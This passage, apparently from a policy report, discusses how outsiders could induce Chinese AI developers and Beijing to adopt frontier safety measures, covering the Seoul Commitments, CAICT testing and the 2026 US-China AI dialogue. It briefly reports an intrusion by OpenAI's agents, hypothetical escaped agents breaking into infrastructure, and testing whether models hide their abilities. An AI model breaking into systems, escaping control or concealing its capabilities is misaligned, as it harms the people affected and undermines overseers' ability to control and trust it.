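Computing power would be a more valuable inducement for many developers, but only Washington can offer most of it. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip Chinese buyers can get under licence. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chips. Offering more of them might therefore achieve little.

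Rented computing power would work better as a conditional benefit than exported chips, because a data centre can cut off a customer that breaks its promise, while a seller cannot take back a delivered chip. But on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on remote access, including access to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent capacity. Washington would have to make an exception to the new rule before it could offer rented computing power.

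Outsiders can check some of a developer's conduct without anyone's permission. For example, FAR.AI and Mindgard both tested Moonshot's safeguards after release. But they could not see which tests Moonshot had run beforehand, or whether it had held back a more dangerous version. Outsiders need the developer's cooperation to learn that.

### Delivery on the Seoul Commitments

Three Chinese developers made safety promises directly to a foreign audience by signing the Seoul Commitments. Zhipu signed in May 2024, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later, bringing the total to 20 signers. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. Zhang and colleagues found that none of the three Chinese firms had done so by November 2025.

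Companies from other countries missed the deadline too. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies with a frontier safety policy that month. If there were exactly 12 and all had signed at Seoul, five of the 17 non-Chinese signers had also failed to publish one. In that case, if nationality made no difference, the chance that all three Chinese signers would be among the eight that failed would be only about 5 percent. The three were much smaller than Google or Microsoft, which may explain part of the gap.

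Since the three companies signed, 01.AI has shifted from training the largest models to business products, many of them built on other developers' models, so a framework from it would now matter less. Zhipu and MiniMax have become listed companies, and Zhipu's models have become much more capable. CNA reports that Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to analyse the July intrusion by OpenAI's agents, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. A model that helps defenders study an attack could also help attackers, so Zhipu has more reason to publish thresholds now than it had in 2024. DeepSeek, which did not sign at Seoul, has since published its own risk policy.

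The Seoul offer's design probably contributed to the poor delivery. Signers received most of the recognition on the day they signed, and the two host governments had no penalty for a company that never published, so a firm was about as likely to receive the benefit whether or not it kept its promise. An outsider could correct this by withholding the benefit until the firm delivers. A foreign cloud company, for example, could agree to list a developer's models only after the developer had published its thresholds, and to remove them if the developer released a model that crossed one.

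### What Beijing can do to a firm that acts alone

Officials could punish a developer for signing a foreign pledge without banning such pledges. The CAC could ask for another round of changes to the developer's next model. The government can also block foreign deals, as it did with the takeover of Manus in April 2026.

Carrying out a pledge could create legal problems that signing it does not. If a developer gave an unreleased model to a British laboratory for testing, Chinese officials might treat this as a technology export and require registration. China's Data Security Law also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. That does not cover foreign safety institutes, but it might cover regulators that can issue fines. Publishing a safety framework carries much less legal risk, because it need not contain data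 or model files.

The clearest case of a technology company acting abroad against its regulator's wishes is the ride-hailing company Didi. It listed in New York in June 2021 although, according to press reports, the CAC had urged it to wait. Within days the CAC ordered app stores to remove Didi's app, and in July 2022 it fined the company just over 8 billion yuan for breaking data and cybersecurity laws. The official grounds were Didi's handling of data, but the timing could easily lead other companies to conclude that it was punished for listing against the CAC's wishes.

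Zhipu, by contrast, joined the AIIA commitments after signing at Seoul, received praise from the CAC for its content controls, and listed in Hong Kong. Signing evidently did not lose it official favour. However, Beijing had signed a declaration at the first summit in the series, so a Chinese firm's signature at Seoul was not very provocative. Zhipu also never delivered the framework that would have let foreigners hold it to account. Its case is therefore weak evidence of how officials would treat a developer that let foreign testers examine an unreleased model.

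Even a modest chance of official displeasure can outweigh a generous offer. Let q be the chance that officials object and L the developer's loss if they do. With V, p1, p0 and c as before, the developer gains from carrying out the promise only when

V × (p1 − p0) > c + q × L

Suppose a foreign customer offers a developer a contract worth 30 million yuan in profit, but only if the developer publishes a safety framework and accepts outside tests. The framework and tests cost 10 million, leaving 20 million. If officials object, they delay the developer's next launch by three months, which costs it 40 million a month, or 120 million. The developer should refuse the contract if it thinks the chance of an objection is above about 17 percent.

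| Chance that officials object | Expected loss | Smallest offer that would persuade the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.4 million yuan | 12.4 million yuan |
| 17% | 20.4 million yuan | 30.4 million yuan |
| 30% | 36 million yuan | 46 million yuan |

In this example, official approval that lowered the risk from 30 to 2 percent would save the outsider 33.6 million yuan, so getting that approval first would be worth some effort.

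### What CAICT and CnAISDA could add

State-linked bodies want things that outsiders can easily supply, such as invitations, joint papers and shared testing tools. Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions. They also see CnAISDA as a sign that China is willing to discuss frontier risk outside the United Nations, the forum it usually prefers. A place in a joint testing exercise with foreign safety institutes would suit both CnAISDA and its members.

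Some members, including CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, already have experience testing models. Some members' tests check, for example, whether a model would advise users on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues found the nature and quality of these tests unclear in some cases. Foreign testers could assess these tests by running them on the same version of an open model, such as one of Alibaba's Qwen series. If a Chinese laboratory found that the model refused 95 percent of dangerous requests and a British one found 60 percent, they could compare their questions and scoring without revealing commercial secrets.

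CnAISDA's leading figures can also carry arguments to senior officials. They include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council. In September 2024 Yao and Xue signed an international statement urging governments to prepare for AI emergencies. Seven months later Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group, that China should build systems to monitor AI, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies. Singer and colleagues think CnAISDA's experts may have influenced him, though Chinese officials had other reasons to plan for emergencies.

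Such influence is slow and hard to measure, and an outsider cannot easily reward it. CnAISDA also has to accommodate different interests. One member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little history in AI and works mainly on industrial policy. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to represent economic development interests alongside the safety specialists.

CAICT offers a more practical route because it already persuades companies to take part in tests and disclosures. A foreign buyer, such as a bank in Singapore, could agree to accept a CAICT certificate instead of running its own checks, provided that CAICT tested for frontier risks and published each company's result. CAICT would gain influence abroad, and developers would have a commercial reason to take part. The bank would still need an independent laboratory to repeat a sample of the tests.

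CAICT's tests are voluntary, so a developer with a bad result might withdraw unless the CAC or the developer's customers cared about the certificate.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

In 2026 the United States took its concerns to the central government. After President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance (SCMP, 2026). Trade negotiators held the first session in September. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent, who lead the two countries' trade talks, set it up within the existing trade consultations.

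During Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, the two governments agreed to hold another session in November and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits. Neither government promised to restrain its developers. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

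Those details matter because an escaped AI agent could look like a deliberate attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche gives the example of agents breaking into sensitive infrastructure in one of the two countries. He sees no clear way for the other government to show that it didn't order the intrusion.

Chinese negotiators seem to want more than a hotline. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, sets out topics for the November talks, including common definitions of "major risk" and "serious loss of control". It also calls for agreement on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen to a side that fails to report.

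The two governments could build on existing rules. Zhang and colleagues describe Chinese guidelines from September 2025 that set four severity levels for incidents at generative AI services. The European code gives developers two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. California allows 24 hours when an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. Officials could choose one severe category from each system and try to agree on a common reporting deadline.

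Testing before release was added to the agenda in November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release. This could help Chinese testers directly. For example, if American specialists explained how they test whether a model can hide its abilities, CAICT could add a similar test to its own programme.

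### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new American chip rules, to which China's foreign and commerce ministries had objected. Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times (2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over chips and export controls unresolved.

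Trump used the same visit to oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. "SI", for "super intelligence", is his administration's preferred term. He also said the technology had some bad elements and needed watching. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he said both leaders wanted regulations, so his position is unclear. China's official account of the meeting described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

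The one concrete result was on military AI. Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military action by itself. VOA found no mention of this in the written statements from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. An oral agreement between leaders can give officials permission to work on a problem, but a Chinese developer could not cite this one as permission to cooperate with foreign testers.

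According to Mint, Bessent's Treasury Department and the National Security Council also directed and wrote the chip rules, which the Commerce Department issued. Bessent, the American official who leads the AI dialogue, therefore also helps decide how much computing power Chinese developers can rent. This could let him make a serious offer, but it also gives Chinese officials reason to see safety talks and chip restrictions as parts of one negotiation.

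The Taiwanese news site UDN reported that the two sides had chosen 27 November for the next session of the dialogue. Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, called an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

Other governments have begun to use the same route. After the Shenzhen summit, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese went to Beijing, where he and Premier Li Qiang agreed to set up a dialogue on AI safety, governance and uses, UDN reports. Australia has far less to offer than the United States, but it may find it easier to keep safety separate from trade because it doesn't write the chip rules that Beijing resents most.

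### Chinese objections to foreign-led clubs

Chinese state media have attacked safety schemes that foreigners designed without China. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI called for slower frontier development. China Daily compared their proposed coordination to a club "whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", as CNA reports. The newspaper argued that a global framework without China would not be truly global. Global Times called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War playbook" meant to hold back Chinese AI.

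This objection has some merit. American developers have the most advanced models, so a freeze could preserve their lead, and a Chinese developer would have had no say in the terms. It applies less well to the Seoul Commitments, since each signer chose its own thresholds and Zhipu was among the original signers. A Chinese company could have kept its promise by writing a framework around the dangers that TC260 lists.

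Once a leading state newspaper has described a foreign safety proposal as an attempt to contain China, a Chinese developer that joins it may appear disloyal, whether or not the description is fair. This raises q in the formula above for every Chinese developer. A Chinese ministry could lower it with a few favourable words, but a foreign customer can't easily do so.

Beijing accepts some foreign participation in safety work, on terms that suit it. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that a foreign ministry spokesman welcomed the talks with Washington while calling for the United Nations to have a central role in AI governance. World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) also recommends a system centred on the UN, and criticises export controls as zero-sum. Its contributors included staff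 from CAICT, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax, and a Cambridge researcher co-led the work. Chinese companies can evidently discuss severe risks with foreigners in a forum that their government supports.

An outsider could act on the objection by inviting Chinese experts before drafting a text, and could choose a form of checking that Chinese officials already use. CNA notes that China relies on duties for developers, state-backed standards and outside testing, and has not proposed the independent monitors inside AI companies that Anthropic has advocated. Joint tests of released models would fit that system much better than a foreign inspector stationed at DeepSeek.

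### Whether Beijing would pass an offer on

The argument for aiming inducements at Beijing is that it controls things developers value. The CAC can hold back a launch, and the filing process has already led companies to retrain models that gave politically unacceptable answers. If the CAC also checked for biological misuse, every developer of a public chatbot would have to respond, including those that would never sign a foreign pledge.

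An offer to Beijing could reach more firms than direct offers, which can make up for a lower chance of success. Suppose an offer to Beijing has a 10 percent chance of leading to a rule that makes 13 developers test for biological misuse, while direct offers to three developers each have an independent 30 percent chance of succeeding. On average, the offer to Beijing would lead 1.3 developers to test, and the direct offers 0.9. But the offer to Beijing would have a 90 percent chance of leading none to test, compared with 34 percent for the direct offers. An outsider with one chance and little time might reasonably prefer the firms, while a government that expects to negotiate for years might prefer Beijing.

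Beijing might accept an offer and pass nothing on to developers. It has gained standing abroad from CnAISDA without giving the association power to test models, and it has published warnings about loss of control that no company has to follow. Foreign praise for such steps would be like the publicity at Seoul, because Beijing would receive it before giving anything up.

Outsiders can make their offer to Beijing conditional too. They could wait for a published document, such as a filing standard with a clause on biological misuse or a CAC notice allowing foreign tests. They could also begin with inducements they can withdraw, such as membership of a testing network. These precautions would limit what outsiders lose if the offer fails, but they wouldn't force Beijing to act, and officials might decide that the offer was too small.

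Beijing might instead use the offer to strengthen content control, which also counts as *anquan*. This would be worse than getting nothing, because foreign money or expertise would help make political censorship more effective. Naming the risk in the agreement would help, but a partner should also avoid sharing general tools for filtering text, because tools that filter text about weapons would filter petitions just as well.

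Zhang and colleagues recommend that China keep frontier risk apart from content rules by treating it as a matter of emergency preparedness and requiring developers to set thresholds for dangerous abilities, with matching safeguards. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 already lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. A threshold for help with biological weapons fits much more naturally into such a plan than into a bank of questions about "core socialist values". But adding thresholds to the plan could still fall far short of creating a check that delays a launch.

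Chinese officials might also use safety as leverage and cooperate only while they hope for better access to chips. This is likely because the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks. Asia Times (2026) reports that some Chinese commentators believe that Washington asked for talks because it feared losing the AI race, and that more restrictions would only speed up Chinese self-sufficiency. If officials share that view, they may value an offer of chips less than Americans expect and ask for more in return for cooperating.

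Some trading of this kind is hard to avoid, because Beijing would have little reason to accept an inducement if it wanted nothing in return. But a quarrel over tariffs could then end the safety work too. To reduce that risk, negotiators could begin with exchanges that help both sides even when relations are bad, such as warnings about escaped agents. They could also seek permission for developers in a form that outlasts a round of talks. A published standard would stay in force if the trade truce expired in January, while an informal understanding between He and Bessent might not.

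The objections also apply to Washington. Trump opposes global rules, and his administration tightened chip access three days before asking for Chinese cooperation. Chinese officials could reasonably doubt that an American promise would survive the next dispute. A smaller offer the United States can clearly keep, such as sharing its testing methods, would be more credible than a large one that depends on several departments.

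### State approval first, company promises second

Outsiders have reason to seek state approval before asking companies for promises, because cooperating without it is risky for developers and Beijing has wider reach than the firms. Developers mainly need to know that the CAC will not hold cooperation against them, and this does not have to involve a new law.

| Stage | Who acts in China | What the outsider offers | What should be visible before the next stage |
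|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | The central government, with the CAC and MIIT | A share in designing common tests | A written notice that developers may publish frameworks and accept foreign tests |
| Joint tests | CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other CnAISDA members | Testing tools and joint publication | Results from both sides on the same open models |
| Company promises | Zhipu, MiniMax and others that volunteer | Foreign customers, or a place in a cloud company's catalogue | Published thresholds and an outside test report |
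| A general rule | The CAC and TC260 | Recognition of Chinese test results abroad | A frontier test that can delay a launch |

The November dialogue was a natural place to begin. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin that month that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. They could start with something much smaller than a common licence, such as one agreed test of whether a system helps people make biological weapons.

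Zhipu and MiniMax are obvious candidates for the third stage because they have already promised a framework. A Chinese notice of approval would remove their best excuse for delay. Outsiders would then learn whether the firms had delayed out of fear of officials or only from lack of interest.

American audit inspections provide a precedent for this order. For years Chinese authorities refused to let the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American regulator of auditors, inspect firms that audited Chinese companies listed in New York. An American law passed in December 2020 put those companies at risk of removal from the stock exchanges. The companies and their auditors could not solve the problem alone because they needed Beijing's permission to open the files. In August 2022 the PCAOB signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry, and that autumn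 its inspectors examined audit files in Hong Kong.

State approval gave foreign inspectors enough access to find faults. The PCAOB found serious deficiencies in all four of the audits it reviewed at KPMG's mainland Chinese firm, and in three of the four it reviewed at PwC's Hong Kong firm.

AI testing would be harder to arrange. Washington could threaten hundreds of companies with the loss of their American listings, but nobody has comparable power over a developer that gives its models away. Auditors also worked to a detailed professional standard, while testers of frontier risk have yet to agree on one. The second stage matters because a company's promise to pass a test means little until both sides accept the test.

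State approval would also give Beijing a veto. Officials could stall for years, or allow only a few well-prepared companies to cooperate. Outsiders should therefore set a date for the first stage and continue work that needs no permission. They can test every important open model from China as soon as it is released, and European regulators can apply their rules to Chinese services as they do to American ones. A bank that wants to use a Chinese model can ask for a safety framework in the contract. If Beijing has not answered by the chosen date, outsiders could make their offer directly to developers, starting by asking for published safety frameworks, which carry less legal risk for developers than handing over an unreleased model.
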